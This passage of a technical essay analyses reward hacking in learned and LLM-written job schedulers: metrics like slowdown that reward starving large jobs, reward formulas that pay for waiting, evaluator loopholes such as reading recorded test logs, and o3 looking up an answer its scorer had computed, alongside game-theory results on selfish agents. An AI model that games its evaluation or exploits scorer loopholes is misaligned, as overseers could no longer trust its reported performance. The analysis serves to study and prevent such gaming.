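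*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other agents with their own goals. If a scheduler favours short jobs, users can split a long job into many short ones to get ahead of their colleagues. The scheduler's metric improves, but the work takes just as much machine time. One form of adversarial Goodhart is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a government reward for dead ones.

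The categories overlap, and the same behaviour can fall into different categories depending on whom the analyst counts as an agent. Policy C is metric manipulation if the learning scheduler is just the operator's tool, but closer to a cobra effect if it is a separate agent that the operator has given an incentive.

### Effort moves to what is measured

Economists studied a related problem in employment contracts. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. A bonus for a measured task makes the worker try harder at that task but draws effort away from the others. Critics of paying teachers by test scores warned for this reason that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

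For a worker who is indifferent to risk, their formula for one measured and one unmeasured task reduces to

best bonus = B₁ − d × B₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and d is the unmeasured effort displaced by each extra unit of measured effort. If B₁ is 3, B₂ is 5 and d is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5, far below the measured task's own value of 3. If the tasks help each other, d is negative and the bonus should exceed 3.

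In an extreme case, it is best to offer no bonus for the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a home-improvement contractor whose punctuality is measurable but whose attention to detail is not. Effort on one directly replaces effort on the other, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to put all their effort into it, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price.

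A scheduler has limited machine time to divide, so measured and unmeasured results compete for it as they do for a worker's effort. The fixed wage transfers less well to schedulers. It works for people because many will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. The equivalent for a learning agent is a constant reward, which is trivially unhackable, but an agent trained from scratch on it would learn nothing.

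### The claim that reward hacking is inevitable

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI and conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium rather than a correctable bug. They divide the quality of an agent's output into several dimensions, only some of which the evaluation covers. The agent has limited effort, and effort on each dimension has diminishing returns.

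The number λ, between 0 and 1, represents how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's own objective, drives the agent's behaviour. If a dimension has weight w in the designer's objective, the agent gives it weight (1 − λ)w, plus λ times its weight in the reward if the evaluation measures it. Wang and Huang prove that the agent then puts too little effort into unmeasured dimensions, and that the overall result is worse than the best possible.

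Distortion is inevitable under the theorem, but the size of the loss can vary widely. Suppose a scheduler divides 100 units of effort between speed, which is measured, and reliability, which isn't. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The designer gives both qualities a weight of one, while the reward gives speed a weight of one and ignores reliability. The best split for the designer is 50 units each. With λ at 0.1, the scheduler spends about 55 units on speed and 45 on reliability, and loses 0.14% of the possible value. With λ at 0.9, it spends about 99 on speed and 1 on reliability, and loses 23%.

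Wang and Huang present their axioms as ones no alignment researcher should be able to deny. These include that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation has fewer, that the agent responds to evaluation, and that resources are limited. But those four axioms do not imply a loss. The designer's objective is itself a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities. An evaluation that reported exactly that number would satisfy the axioms, because it would have only one dimension, and an agent that maximised it would do what the designer wanted.

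The proof therefore rests on the additional assumption that the agent's weights give some qualities no reward, which Wang and Huang state separately from the axioms. This is plausible for most real systems, since no cluster has a sensor for everything its users care about. But whether it holds depends on what each system's evaluation omits, and a limited number of measurements does not guarantee it.

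The strict loss also requires that the best possible policy put some effort specifically into an unmeasured quality. If each unit of effort on speed in the example also counted as 0.9 units on reliability, the best policy would put all 100 units into speed. The agent would do the same at any λ, so nothing would be lost. This is a counterexample to Wang and Huang's claim that when effort on one quality also improves another, the distortion shrinks but persists unless the overlap is perfect.

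A second result concerns agents that use tools. Each pair of tools can interact, so the number of possible failures grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Five tools have 10 pairs, and twenty have 190. If evaluation effort grows more slowly than that, the share of dimensions it covers falls towards zero. Wang and Huang conclude that hacking grows more severe without limit, but their calculation counts dimensions without weighing how much each one matters, and one unmeasured deadline could do more harm than a hundred unmeasured interactions that rarely matter.

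*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also calls reward hacking inevitable, because training compresses complex human goals into simpler signals. But this compression harms the goal only when it discards something that matters and that the agent can sacrifice for a higher score.

Neither argument establishes that the harm is large. Wang and Huang leave experiments to future work, and they state only as a conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will start to degrade the evaluation itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, regard most reported reward hacking as benign and usually fixable by changing the objective. They prove that a fixed objective that judges only outcomes can lead to catastrophe, but only under further conditions, including that the agent is very capable and that the designer cannot supply an impractically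 large amount of information about the goal. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable results.

A scheduler's permitted actions are one such limit. A scheduler that can only reorder a queue can delay useful jobs, but it cannot fill the machines with duplicates as policy C does.

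## What common scheduling metrics reward by mistake

A scheduler that can only reorder the queue can't duplicate work, but the order alone can change several of the usual metrics a great deal. A single scheduler can therefore raise its score without the machines doing any more work.

### One long job and ten short ones

Eleven jobs are waiting for a machine that runs one job at a time. One takes ten hours, and the other ten take an hour each.

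| Measure | Short jobs first | Long job first |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response time | 6.8 hours | 15 hours |
| Mean slowdown | 5.2 | 14.2 |
| Makespan | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Utilisation | 100% | 100% |
| Response time weighted by job size | 12.75 hours | 12.75 hours |

The last row is the average response time, with each job weighted by the machine time it uses. Under short-first, the short jobs finish at hours one to ten, which adds up to 55. The long job finishes at hour 20 and counts ten times, so the average is (55 + 200) / 20 = 12.75. Under long-first it is (155 + 100) / 20, which is also 12.75.

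Running the short jobs first is probably better here, since ten jobs finish ten hours sooner and only one finishes ten hours later. But this order would improve mean response time and mean slowdown just as much if the long job were the only urgent one. And if a new one-hour job arrived every hour, a strict short-first rule would never start the long job.

An evaluation that averages only over finished jobs can hide even that. At hour ten, short-first has finished ten jobs with a mean response time of 5.5 hours. The long job has waited for ten hours and is not counted in the mean. If the scheduler never runs it, the mean stays at 5.5 hours instead of rising to 6.8.

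Leaving out unfinished jobs can also reverse a ranking. Under long-first, the only job finished by hour ten is the long one, which never waited, so mean slowdown is a perfect 1 while ten other jobs are still in the queue. Short-first scores 5.5. A more sensible measure is mean time in the system, with each unfinished job counted at its age so far, which is 5.9 hours for short-first and 10 hours for long-first.

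### What each metric leaves out

Operators use utilisation to check that expensive machines are not idle, and makespan to see when a whole batch will be done. For a fixed set of jobs with fixed running times, each metric can be calculated from the other, because utilisation is the total work divided by the machine time available until the last job ends. In *Metrics for Packing Efficiency and Fairness of HPC Cluster Batch Job Scheduling*, Goponenko and colleagues argue that neither is useful for comparing schedulers when jobs arrive over time, since both depend only on when the last job finishes.

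Suppose one more one-hour job arrives at hour 30. A scheduler that starts immediately finishes the first eleven jobs at hour 20, waits, and finishes the last job at hour 31. Another scheduler leaves the machine idle until hour 10, finishes the first eleven jobs at hour 30, and also finishes the last at hour 31. Both have a makespan of 31 hours and 68% utilisation, although the second finishes eleven jobs ten hours later than necessary.

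Utilisation can also rise when jobs take longer. A job placed far from its data may occupy a machine for an extra hour waiting for the data, and that hour counts as use.

Mean response time is closer to what users experience, but it gives every job the same weight. Goponenko and colleagues imagine two users with the same amount of computing to do. One submits a single job that needs ten machines, and the other submits ten jobs that need one machine each. If the cluster has ten machines and every job takes an hour, the mean response time is 1.09 hours when the small jobs run first and 1.91 hours when the big job runs first. The cluster does equally valuable work in either order, so a scheduler that minimises mean response time gives the second user priority only for having split the work up.

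Slowdown reflects the idea that people with longer jobs can tolerate longer waits, but it gives very short jobs a lot of weight. A ten-second job that waits five minutes has a slowdown of 31. A day-long job that waits a day has a slowdown of 2 and would have to wait 30 days to add as much to the total as the ten-second job.

Bounded slowdown counts any job shorter than a floor, usually ten seconds, as if it lasted that long, so the score of the ten-second job above doesn't change. Raising the floor to one hour would let a one-minute job wait 59 minutes and still get a perfect score. Goponenko and colleagues call the floor a crude patch, and they object that the metric almost completely ignores the long, demanding jobs that large scientific clusters exist to run.

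Load balance measures how evenly work is spread across machines. It is meant to stop jobs from queueing at one machine while another is free, but an even spread does not always make jobs finish sooner. Suppose a fast machine takes one hour per job, a slow one takes four, and four identical jobs are waiting. Giving each machine two jobs balances the counts, but the mean response time is 3.75 hours. Running all four on the fast machine leaves the slow one idle but cuts the mean to 2.5 hours.

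Some operators want to pack work onto fewer machines instead of balancing it. *Learning to Score* (Asenov, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters, can favour either the least-used or the most-used machines. Spreading work out protects a user-facing service if a cluster fails, while packing it together can shorten network delays for machine learning. Balance is a means to goals like these. In experiments covered below, load balancing also did worse than learning agents.

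### Better slowdown, longer waits for large jobs

Goponenko and colleagues tested how far slowdown can diverge from the other aims by running simulations on real job logs from six high-performance computing (HPC) clusters, large shared machines used for scientific work. Their baseline scheduler takes jobs in order of arrival and uses *backfilling*. When a job has to wait, the scheduler reserves machines for it at the earliest possible time, and a later job may run first only if it does not delay that reservation.

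They then reordered the queue to put the smallest jobs first. A job's size, or *area*, is the number of machines it needs multiplied by its running time. The changes below are relative to the baseline, assuming the scheduler knows every running time in advance. Lower values are better in every column.

| Job log | Mean bounded slowdown | Mean response time | Area-weighted response time |
|---|---|---|---|
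| KTH-SP2 | −69% | −17% | +68% |
| CTC-SP2 | −83% | −33% | +632% |
| SDSC-SP2 | −77% | +72% | +995% |
| SDSC-BLUE | −88% | −38% | +269% |
| CEA-CURIE | −84% | −21% | +20% |
| BW201911 | −92% | −47% | +17% |

*Area-weighted response time*, the size-weighted measure from the eleven-job example, rose elevenfold on the SDSC-SP2 log, even though slowdown improved by 77%. The scheduler cleared small jobs quickly and nearly starved the large ones. On that log, the smallest 80% of jobs account for less than 5% of the computation, and the largest 5% account for more than half. Mean response time also favours small jobs, but even that got worse because the machines were so poorly packed.

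Favouring short jobs did much less damage when it only affected how gaps in the schedule were filled. EASY backfilling, the most common method in practice, reserves machines only for the first job in the queue and fills the gaps with other jobs that fit. Letting the shortest jobs fill the gaps first lowered bounded slowdown on every log, and area-weighted response time was at most 10% above the baseline. No job could wait forever, because the first job in the queue still had its reservation. Favouring short jobs is therefore a reasonable trade under some rules and very harmful under others, and the slowdown figure does not distinguish between them.

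Another example in the same study looks more like reward hacking, because it involves a program tuned automatically for slowdown. Backfilling needs an estimate of how long each job will run. Goponenko and colleagues compared several ways of predicting this, including a machine-learning model that earlier researchers had tuned to reduce bounded slowdown. Backfilling with the model's predictions instead of users' own time limits lowered slowdown on five of the six logs. But the model predicted running times poorly, and on four of the logs it did worse than guessing the average running time for every job.

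The model could probably have made more accurate predictions if its developers had tuned it for accuracy. Wrong estimates can lower slowdown when they happen to move short jobs forward, so tuning for slowdown does not reliably eliminate them. When Goponenko and colleagues used the predictions in their baseline scheduler, a measure combining packing with fairness to long-waiting jobs worsened on every log, by 44% to 1,838%. They think this was probably because the model often predicted times that were too short, which lets later jobs move ahead of earlier ones.

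These are simulations of simple rules, with one type of resource and running times that do not depend on the schedule. In *Qualitatively Analyzing Optimization Objectives in the Design of HPC Resource Manager*, Boëzennec, Dufossé and Pallez (2024) reproduced a recent, high-impact batch scheduler that used a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. They also studied how running-time estimates affect scheduling. They conclude that a claim such as "our work improves the literature by X%" can hide caveats so serious that the results oppose the researchers' actual goals. They call mean bounded slowdown and mean response time "hazardous" as the basis for a purely numerical comparison on HPC clusters.

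*A Reinforcement Learning Based Backfilling Strategy for HPC Batch Jobs* (2024) reports average bounded slowdown up to 59% better than EASY backfilling. Based on Goponenko and colleagues' figures, backfilling the shortest jobs first lowers bounded slowdown by roughly 5% to 50% relative to EASY when both rely on users' time limits. The comparison is loose because the tests differ, but a learned scheduler could plausibly achieve much of such a gain just by favouring short jobs. Readers cannot tell from the 59% figure whether large jobs waited longer.

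### The recommended alternatives

Both groups recommend area-weighted response time. In the baseline simulations, it improved only when computation moved earlier, which is close to what operators mean by packing jobs well. Reordering the eleven jobs leaves it at 12.75 hours, so a scheduler cannot improve its score just by serving small jobs first.

For the same reason, the measure doesn't help choose between the two orders. It counts ten people each waiting an extra ten hours for one-hour jobs the same as one person waiting an extra ten hours for a ten-hour job. Goponenko and colleagues therefore pair it with the measure that gives more weight to work that has waited longer.

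Area-weighted response time is also less neutral about job size than they claim. They state that cutting a job into shorter pieces, run one after another in the same slot, does not affect the result. In the eleven-job example, cutting the long job into ten one-hour pieces lowers the metric from 12.75 to 10.5 hours, even though the machine does the same work at the same times, because the early pieces count as finished before the last one is. The drop is the same for any order of the other jobs, so it does not bias a comparison of schedulers on one fixed log. It would matter if the scheduler could cut up jobs itself, or if an operator compared this month with last month after users had changed how they split their jobs. Another of their measures, the average of the weighted response time and the weighted waiting time, avoids the problem and gives 10 hours with or without the cut.

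Goponenko and colleagues also base the weights on the assumption that the knowledge a job produces is proportional to the machine time it uses. This holds only if all the code is about equally efficient and all the projects equally important. A badly written program that needs twice the machine time gets twice the weight. If the scheduler's choices affect running times, they change the weights too, and Goponenko and colleagues note that the measure would then need adjusting.

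The two groups disagree about utilisation, which Boëzennec and colleagues consider a good objective despite some limitations. Part of the disagreement may come from the period over which it is measured. The scheduler that idled for ten hours has the same utilisation as the prompt one over all 31 hours, but over the first 20 hours, while jobs were waiting, its utilisation is 50% and the prompt scheduler's is 100%. Utilisation measured over busy periods does reflect wasted machine time, but it doesn't show whose jobs ran.

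For some pathological cases, Boëzennec and colleagues suggest adding the standard deviation of throughput, which measures how unevenly a cluster delivers its results. This would not distinguish the two orders of the eleven jobs, because in both, one job finishes in each of eleven hours and none in the other nine, so the standard deviation of jobs finished per hour is the same.

### Rewards that match a metric exactly

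After choosing a metric, an engineer still has to turn it into a reward that the agent receives while it works. DeepRM gives the agent a fixed penalty for each unfinished job at every time step. This works exactly for any average of response times, weighted or not, because each job's total penalty is its per-step penalty multiplied by its response time.

Applied to the eleven jobs, different penalties give these totals:

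| Target metric | Hourly penalty, long job | Hourly penalty, each short job | Total, short-first | Total, long-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean slowdown | 0.1 | 1 | 57 | 156 |
| Mean response time | 1 | 1 | 75 | 165 |
| Area-weighted response time | 10 | 1 | 255 | 255 |

Dividing the first two rows by eleven jobs, and the third by 20 hours of work, recovers the figures for the two schedules. Under the slowdown reward, the penalty for each hour the long job waits is a tenth of the penalty for a short job, which is consistent with DeepRM's tendency to hold big jobs back.

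Decima, a 2019 scheduler for data-processing clusters by Mao, Alizadeh and others, applies the same idea to decisions that come at irregular times. After each decision, the agent loses the time since the previous one multiplied by the number of jobs then in the system. The justification is Little's law, a result from queueing theory:

mean number of jobs in the system = arrival rate × mean response time

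The scheduler does not control the arrival rate, so lowering the average number of jobs in the system lowers mean response time in the same proportion. In the eleven-job example, the arrival rate over the 20 hours is 11/20 = 0.55 jobs per hour. Short-first averages 3.75 jobs in the system, so its mean response time is 3.75 / 0.55 = 6.8 hours, as before. Long-first averages 8.25 jobs, which gives a mean response time of 15 hours.

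Unlike an average over finished jobs, these rewards penalise the agent for every job that is still waiting. But the incentive is weaker if a training run stops too early. If the agent has finished the ten short jobs and the run ends at hour 20, the response-time penalty is 75 whether the agent starts the long job at hour 10 or never starts it, because the job is unfinished for all 20 hours. Neglecting the long job increases the penalty only if the run is longer.

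A scheduler on a real cluster also lacks information that the metric depends on. In *Job Scheduling for HPC Clusters*, Goponenko, Lamar and colleagues have a solver search for the best schedule every time a job arrives or ends. Even when the solver uses the same formula the researchers use to judge the final schedule, its score for a plan can differ from the eventual result, because it has only estimates of running times and does not know what jobs are still to come. This difference is ordinary error rather than reward hacking.

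Matching an agent's reward exactly to the system objective does not fix flaws in the objective itself. If the objective is slowdown, an agent rewarded on exactly that metric will pursue whatever undesirable behaviour improves it.

### Two schedulers from 2026

Recent systems still differ in how closely they tie the reward to the metric. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *SCALE*, schedule the steps of language-model workflows, such as calls to software tools, on servers of different speeds. Their objective is mean response time, counted from the arrival of the whole workflow. A fixed rule picks the next step to run and the agent picks a server. The reward for a valid choice is

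reward = e^(−execution time) − 0.1 × communication cost

with the communication cost scaled to its maximum. A third term, for energy, was switched off in the experiments.

Xu and colleagues describe the reward as aligned with the objective but "not strictly equivalent", because it includes penalties for communication and energy. The main reward term creates a larger difference, because it depends on how long a step will run on the chosen server, not on how long the step has already waited. Choosing a busy server counts as an invalid action, which carries a penalty of only 0.001 and moves the clock forward.

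Consider a single step with nothing queued behind it, and ignore communication. The step would take one second on a fast server that is busy for the next ten seconds, or three seconds on a slow server that is free now. With the slow server, the step finishes after three seconds and the reward is e^(−3), about 0.05. Suppose each invalid action moves the clock by one second. The agent can then pick the busy server ten times and use it once it is free. This gives a return of about 0.32 after the penalties and SCALE's discount of 1% per action, more than six times as high, but the step finishes after 11 seconds instead of three.

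This is a calculation from the formula, and Xu and colleagues do not report agents behaving this way. The incentive would be weaker in a busy system where waiting postpones the rewards for other steps. They do notice a related side effect. The clock advances only on invalid actions, so an agent that takes more of them sees more workflows arrive and can finish more steps within the same simulated duration.

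They therefore judge the trained agent by mean response time instead of the number of steps completed. This is sensible because a policy that gamed the reward by waiting would usually have longer response times. But their mean covers only completed steps. The last steps of a workflow have usually been in the system longest, so leaving them unfinished would lower the mean.

The reward in *Learning to Score* follows the chosen metric much more directly. Asenov and colleagues let a conventional scheduler place jobs by filtering out unsuitable machines, then ranking the rest with several scoring functions. The agent only sets the weights of those functions. In each experiment, it tries several settings and then receives a single reward, the percentage by which its best attempt improved the metric over the default weights.

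There is little room here for the reward to rise while the metric gets worse. The agent also cannot override the filters, run duplicates or refuse to place a job. But if the operator chooses a poor metric, the agent will tune the scheduler to it. Rewarding only the best attempt also favours lucky measurements. If ten settings are equally good and each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5%, the best of the ten will look about 8% better than average.

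Asenov and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning agents often find unintended shortcuts in their training environment. They therefore give the agent only coarse information about the cluster and its workload, so that it cannot learn tricks specific to the training cases. This addresses overfitting but would not help with a shortcut that works on every cluster, such as favouring short jobs to reduce slowdown.

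On average, the tuned weights improved performance by 33% over fixed weights and by 12% over the best competing method. Some tests used clusters larger than those in training, but all the tests were run in a simulator. In *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) review research on learned scheduling and caution that a model's results may not carry over to the complete system around it. They find that the field has no common basis for judging long-run performance.

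### Schedulers written by language models

Language models can also write scheduling code. Usually, a model proposes a program, an automatic evaluator runs it on test workloads and scores it, and the model bases new programs on the best ones so far. The finished scheduler can run without a neural network, but the search still optimises whatever the evaluator measures.

*Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) and its successor, *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), promote using AI to research computer system performance. *Barbarians at the Gate* predicts that AI will take over much of the work of discovering and tuning algorithms, while human researchers concentrate on formulating problems and setting direction. For a scheduler, formulating the problem includes choosing the metric and the test workloads, so people would still do the part of the work where the slowdown results went wrong.

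Written code also gives the search more freedom than a handful of weights. If the evaluator averages over finished jobs, a program can improve its score by never starting the long ones. If the evaluator replays a recorded log and lets the program read the whole file, the program can look up which jobs will arrive next, which no scheduler could do on a live cluster. Both examples are hypothetical, though the second resembles o3's search for the answer that its scoring program had already computed.

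An engineer can block these two loopholes by counting unfinished jobs and by running the evaluator where the program cannot read its data. Neither measure would stop a program from starving large jobs to lower mean bounded slowdown, because the evaluator rewards exactly that. If the program's code is short enough to read, an engineer may at least see the rule that sorts the queue by size.

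## When each agent's reward rises and the system gets worse

When many agents share a system, it can do badly even if the system objective is sound and each agent's reward is sensible. The failures in the last section came from flawed metrics or from rewards that didn't match them. Here the cause is an *externality*, which is harm that one agent's choice does to others and that its own reward leaves out. The long-job agent in the small cluster created one when it jumped the queue.

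### Ten jobs and two servers

Ten jobs arrive together, each with its own agent that picks one of two servers. On server A, each job takes as many minutes as there are jobs on that server. On server B, each job takes 10 minutes, however many jobs there are. Each agent's reward is minus its own job's time, and the system objective G is minus the total time of all ten jobs.

The total time is lowest with five jobs on A and five on B, at 25 + 50 = 75 minutes. But a job on B takes 10 minutes and would take only 6 on A, so its agent moves it, and other agents do the same.

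| Jobs on A | Minutes saved by the job that just moved | Minutes added to the jobs already on A | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | – | – | 75 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 76 |
| 7 | 3 | 6 | 79 |
| 8 | 2 | 7 | 84 |
| 9 | 1 | 8 | 91 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 100 |

Each of the first four moves raises the mover's reward and lowers G. The last job neither gains nor loses by moving, so when jobs choose selfishly, nine or ten end up on A. Both outcomes are *Nash equilibria*, meaning no agent can raise its own reward by changing only its own choice. With all ten jobs on A, five are worse off than under the best split and none is better off.

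This happens even when no agent makes a mistake, because an agent that predicts the others perfectly still moves its job to A. If each agent's reward also subtracted the delay its job causes other jobs, it would prevent even the first move, which saves the agent 4 minutes but delays other jobs by 5.

The damage also depends on G. If the operator cared only about makespan, selfish choices would do no harm here, because the last job finishes at minute 10 under every split.

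### The price of anarchy

The *price of anarchy* is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For the ten jobs, it is 100/75, or 4/3. The *price of stability* is the same ratio for the best equilibrium, here 91/75, or about 1.21.

In congestion games, a resource becomes slower as more agents use it. *Congestion Games with Linearly Independent Paths* (Fotakis, 2008) lists the main known limits on the price of anarchy in these games. If each job picks one server from a common set and delays are linear (a fixed time plus a fixed amount per job), the price of anarchy is at most 4/3. The ten-job example reaches this maximum.

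The limit rises to 5/2 when a job may need several servers, as Koutsoupias and Christodoulou proved in *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games*. A version of their worst case needs only three jobs and six servers. Each visit to a server takes as many minutes as there are jobs using it. In the good plan, each job visits two servers that no other job uses, which takes 2 minutes per job. In the bad plan, each job visits three servers and shares two of them with one other job each, which takes 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 minutes. If one job switches to its two servers from the good plan, it shares one with two other jobs and the other with one, so it still takes 3 + 2 = 5 minutes. The bad plan is therefore an equilibrium, with a total of 15 minutes instead of 6.

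The proof that nothing worse can happen is short. In an equilibrium, no job would be faster if it alone switched to its part of the best plan. Suppose a server has *a* jobs in the equilibrium and *b* in the best plan. A job that switches to it would find at most *a* others there, so its visit would take at most *a* + 1 minutes. Adding this up over all the jobs gives

equilibrium total ≤ sum over servers of b(a + 1)

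For whole numbers, b(a + 1) is at most a²/3 + 5b²/3. The sum of a² over all servers is the equilibrium total, because on each server *a* jobs spend *a* minutes each, and the sum of b² is the best total. The equilibrium total is therefore at most a third of itself plus five thirds of the best total, and so at most 5/2 times the best total.

In the three-job example, the good plan is also an equilibrium, so agents that start there will stay there. In the ten-job example, even the best equilibrium is 21% worse than the best split. *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria* (Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, 2005) gives an upper bound of 1.6 on the price of stability, the ratio of the best equilibrium's total delay to the optimum's, for linear congestion games in general.

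The 5/2 limit applies when agents don't randomise and the system objective is average time. If the objective is instead the time of the slowest job and the agents have different options, Koutsoupias and Christodoulou show that the ratio can grow with the square root of the number of agents. Steeper delays also widen the gap between selfish choices and the best split. If each job on server A took n²/10 minutes, where n is the number of jobs there, ten jobs could still end up on A for a total of 100 minutes, while the best split would total 61.6. Waiting times in a real queue rise even more steeply as a machine approaches full load, so neither 4/3 nor 5/2 is a safe estimate for a busy cluster.

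If selfish agents choosing among parallel servers take turns switching to their best option, they reach an equilibrium after at most one move each, as Fotakis notes. In more complicated networks, the number of moves can grow exponentially. Agents that learn by trial and error don't switch in such an orderly way, so these counts are only a rough guide to training.

### Braess's paradox

Adding capacity can also make selfish agents slower, a result known as Braess's paradox. *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* (Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with four drivers who have the same start and destination. Each of the two routes has a narrow road, which takes 10 minutes per car using it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. Two drivers take each route, so everyone arrives in 20 +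 45 = 65 minutes.

The city then builds a road from the end of the first narrow road to the start of the second, and this new road takes no time to drive. A driver can now use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones.

| Drivers using the new road | Latest switcher's time, before and after switching | Total minutes for all four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 260 |
| 1 | 65 → 50 | 265 |
| 2 | 75 → 60 | 270 |
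| 3 | 75 → 70 | 295 |
| 4 | 85 → 80 | 320 |

Every switch helps the driver who makes it, yet all four end up with 80-minute journeys. A driver who went back to a wide road alone would take 85 minutes. The drivers could still return to the old 65-minute arrangement, but none of them has a reason to stick to it.

A cluster could have the same problem if each job ran in two stages, with a fast shared server and a slow dedicated one for each stage. A new network link that let jobs use the shared server for both stages would correspond to the connecting road. An operator who tested the link with one job would measure a large improvement.

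Kwon and colleagues also cite the closure of the Strand, a street in London, as a real case. But their evidence is the council's statement that closing it would improve traffic, which is weaker than measured journey times.

### Users who game the scheduler

People also exploit schedulers. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) describes a cluster with separate quotas for "map" slots, which process pieces of a dataset, and "reduce" slots, which combine the results. Some users noticed that the map quota was low and ran their map work in the reduce slots. At a search company, users could have dedicated machines if they kept them busy enough, so some added loops that used the processor without doing useful work. Policy C raised utilisation in a similar way with duplicate jobs. These are anecdotes and don't show how common such tricks are.

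A scheduler is *strategy-proof* if no user can get a better allocation by lying about what their jobs need. A scheduler that divided processors in proportion to users' requests would not be strategy-proof, because users could get more processors by overstating their needs.

Dominant Resource Fairness is a strategy-proof rule that gives users equal shares of their dominant resources, where a user's dominant resource is the one of which they need the largest share. It raises these shares together until a resource runs out. *Dominant Resource Fairness in Cloud Computing Systems with Heterogeneous Servers* (Wang, Li and Liang, 2014) repeats an example from the original paper on the rule, in which two users share 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Ann's tasks (the names are added here) each need 1 processor and 4 GB, and Bob's each need 3 processors and 1 GB. Ann's dominant resource is memory and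 Bob's is processors. The rule gives Ann three tasks and Bob two, so each has two thirds of their dominant resource.

If Ann falsely claims to need 2 processors per task, the rule allocates all the processors sooner and stops at 2.25 tasks for her and 1.5 for Bob (the model allows fractions). She gets three quarters of a task less than if she had told the truth.

The guarantee holds when users need resources in fixed proportions, as Parkes, Procaccia and Shah assume in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*. The rule also treats the cluster as one machine. If the same capacity is split between a server with 1 processor and 14 GB and another with 8 processors and 4 GB, Ann can fit only two tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore extend the rule to separate servers. Bonald and Roberts (2014) argue in *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance through Proportional Fairness* that strategy-proofness has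 to be reconsidered when jobs arrive and finish over time, and they prefer a different rule.

Strategy-proofness prevents learning agents from raising their reward through false requests, which they might otherwise discover by trial and error. It does not address externalities, so the ten agents never lie about their jobs and still end up with a total of 91 or 100 minutes.

### Is this reward hacking?

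Kwon and colleagues write that the outcome in Braess's paradox is not a byproduct of reward hacking but "a direct result of rational behavior". Each car does what its passenger wants, which is to arrive sooner. They also reject the simple fix of rewarding every car for the city's average commute, because they assume that passengers care about their own commutes.

The opposing argument is that the engineer chose the wrong rewards. As Wolpert and Tumer pointed out, an engineer who builds all the agents can choose every reward freely. If those agents then crowd onto server A, the engineer gave them a reward that left out most of what mattered, which is the scope error in Pan and colleagues' classification. The reward is also hackable under Skalse and colleagues' formal definition, because with the other nine agents' choices held fixed, a move from B to A raises the agent's reward and lowers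 G.

The ten-job case still looks different from the reward hacking in earlier sections. In the merging task, mean speed rose while commutes got longer, so an operator who saw only the proxy would have been pleased. In the ten-job case, the agents' rewards add up exactly to G, so an operator who adds them up will see the decline. In Braess's paradox, every driver ends up with a lower reward than before the road opened. Each agent has raised its reward relative to its alternatives at the time, but none ends up with a high reward.

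Both sides are right about different systems. A passenger's own travel time is a goal in itself, so a car that minimises it is not optimising a proxy. On a cluster with a single owner, one job's response time matters only for its effect on the cluster's overall performance, so rewarding an agent for that time alone is a design error.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) makes this distinction more precise. In a delegation game, each person (the principal) hands decisions to one agent, and the agents then interact. A *control* failure occurs when an agent does not act as its principal would like. A *cooperation* failure occurs when the agents work badly together, even if each serves its own principal well. Either failure can come from a problem with alignment (what the agents are trying to achieve) or capability (how well they can achieve it). The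 scheduling cases in the table are illustrations.

| | Alignment problem | Capability problem |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The agent minimises average waiting, but its user has a deadline | The agent has the right goal but misjudges which server is faster |
| Cooperation | Two users both need the fast server at noon | Two agents would gain by taking turns but have no way to arrange it |

If the ten jobs belong to ten users who each want a fast result, the crowding on A is a cooperation failure. If they all belong to one owner who cares about the total, it is a control failure, because every agent pursues something other than what its principal wants. The behaviour and the delays are identical. (The model pairs each principal with one agent, so a single owner has to enter it as ten principals with the same preferences.)

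Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfect control alone guarantees very little. Suppose two users' agents each have a setting that speeds up their own job by 1 minute and delays the other job by 100 minutes. Each agent gains by switching it on whatever the other does, so both do, and both jobs finish 99 minutes later. Each user's result could have ranged from 1 minute faster to 100 minutes slower, so the agents lose 99 of those 101 minutes. By their theorem, the lost fraction can come arbitrarily close to 100%, even in a game with only one equilibrium. The 4/3 and 5/2 limits don't apply here because they assume a particular kind of delay.

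Agents that cooperate perfectly can also serve a user badly if their rewards use different scales. If one agent counts delay in seconds and another in minutes, maximising the sum of their rewards gives a minute of the first user's time sixty times the weight of a minute of the second's. The resulting plan can cause much more total delay than necessary, even though no other plan would be better for both users.

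In simulations of small random games, the principals did better as each of the four factors in the table improved, and alignment mattered more than capability. Sourbut and colleagues attribute that ranking to the ease of coordinating in small games, so it may not hold on a large cluster.

### Manheim's multi-party failures

The ten agents understand their situation perfectly, whereas *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) is mainly about agents whose models of the system leave out or misjudge other agents. The paper extends Manheim and Garrabrant's work on Goodhart's law and lists five failure modes. The scheduling examples are again illustrations.

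| Failure mode | What happens | In scheduling |
|---|---|---|
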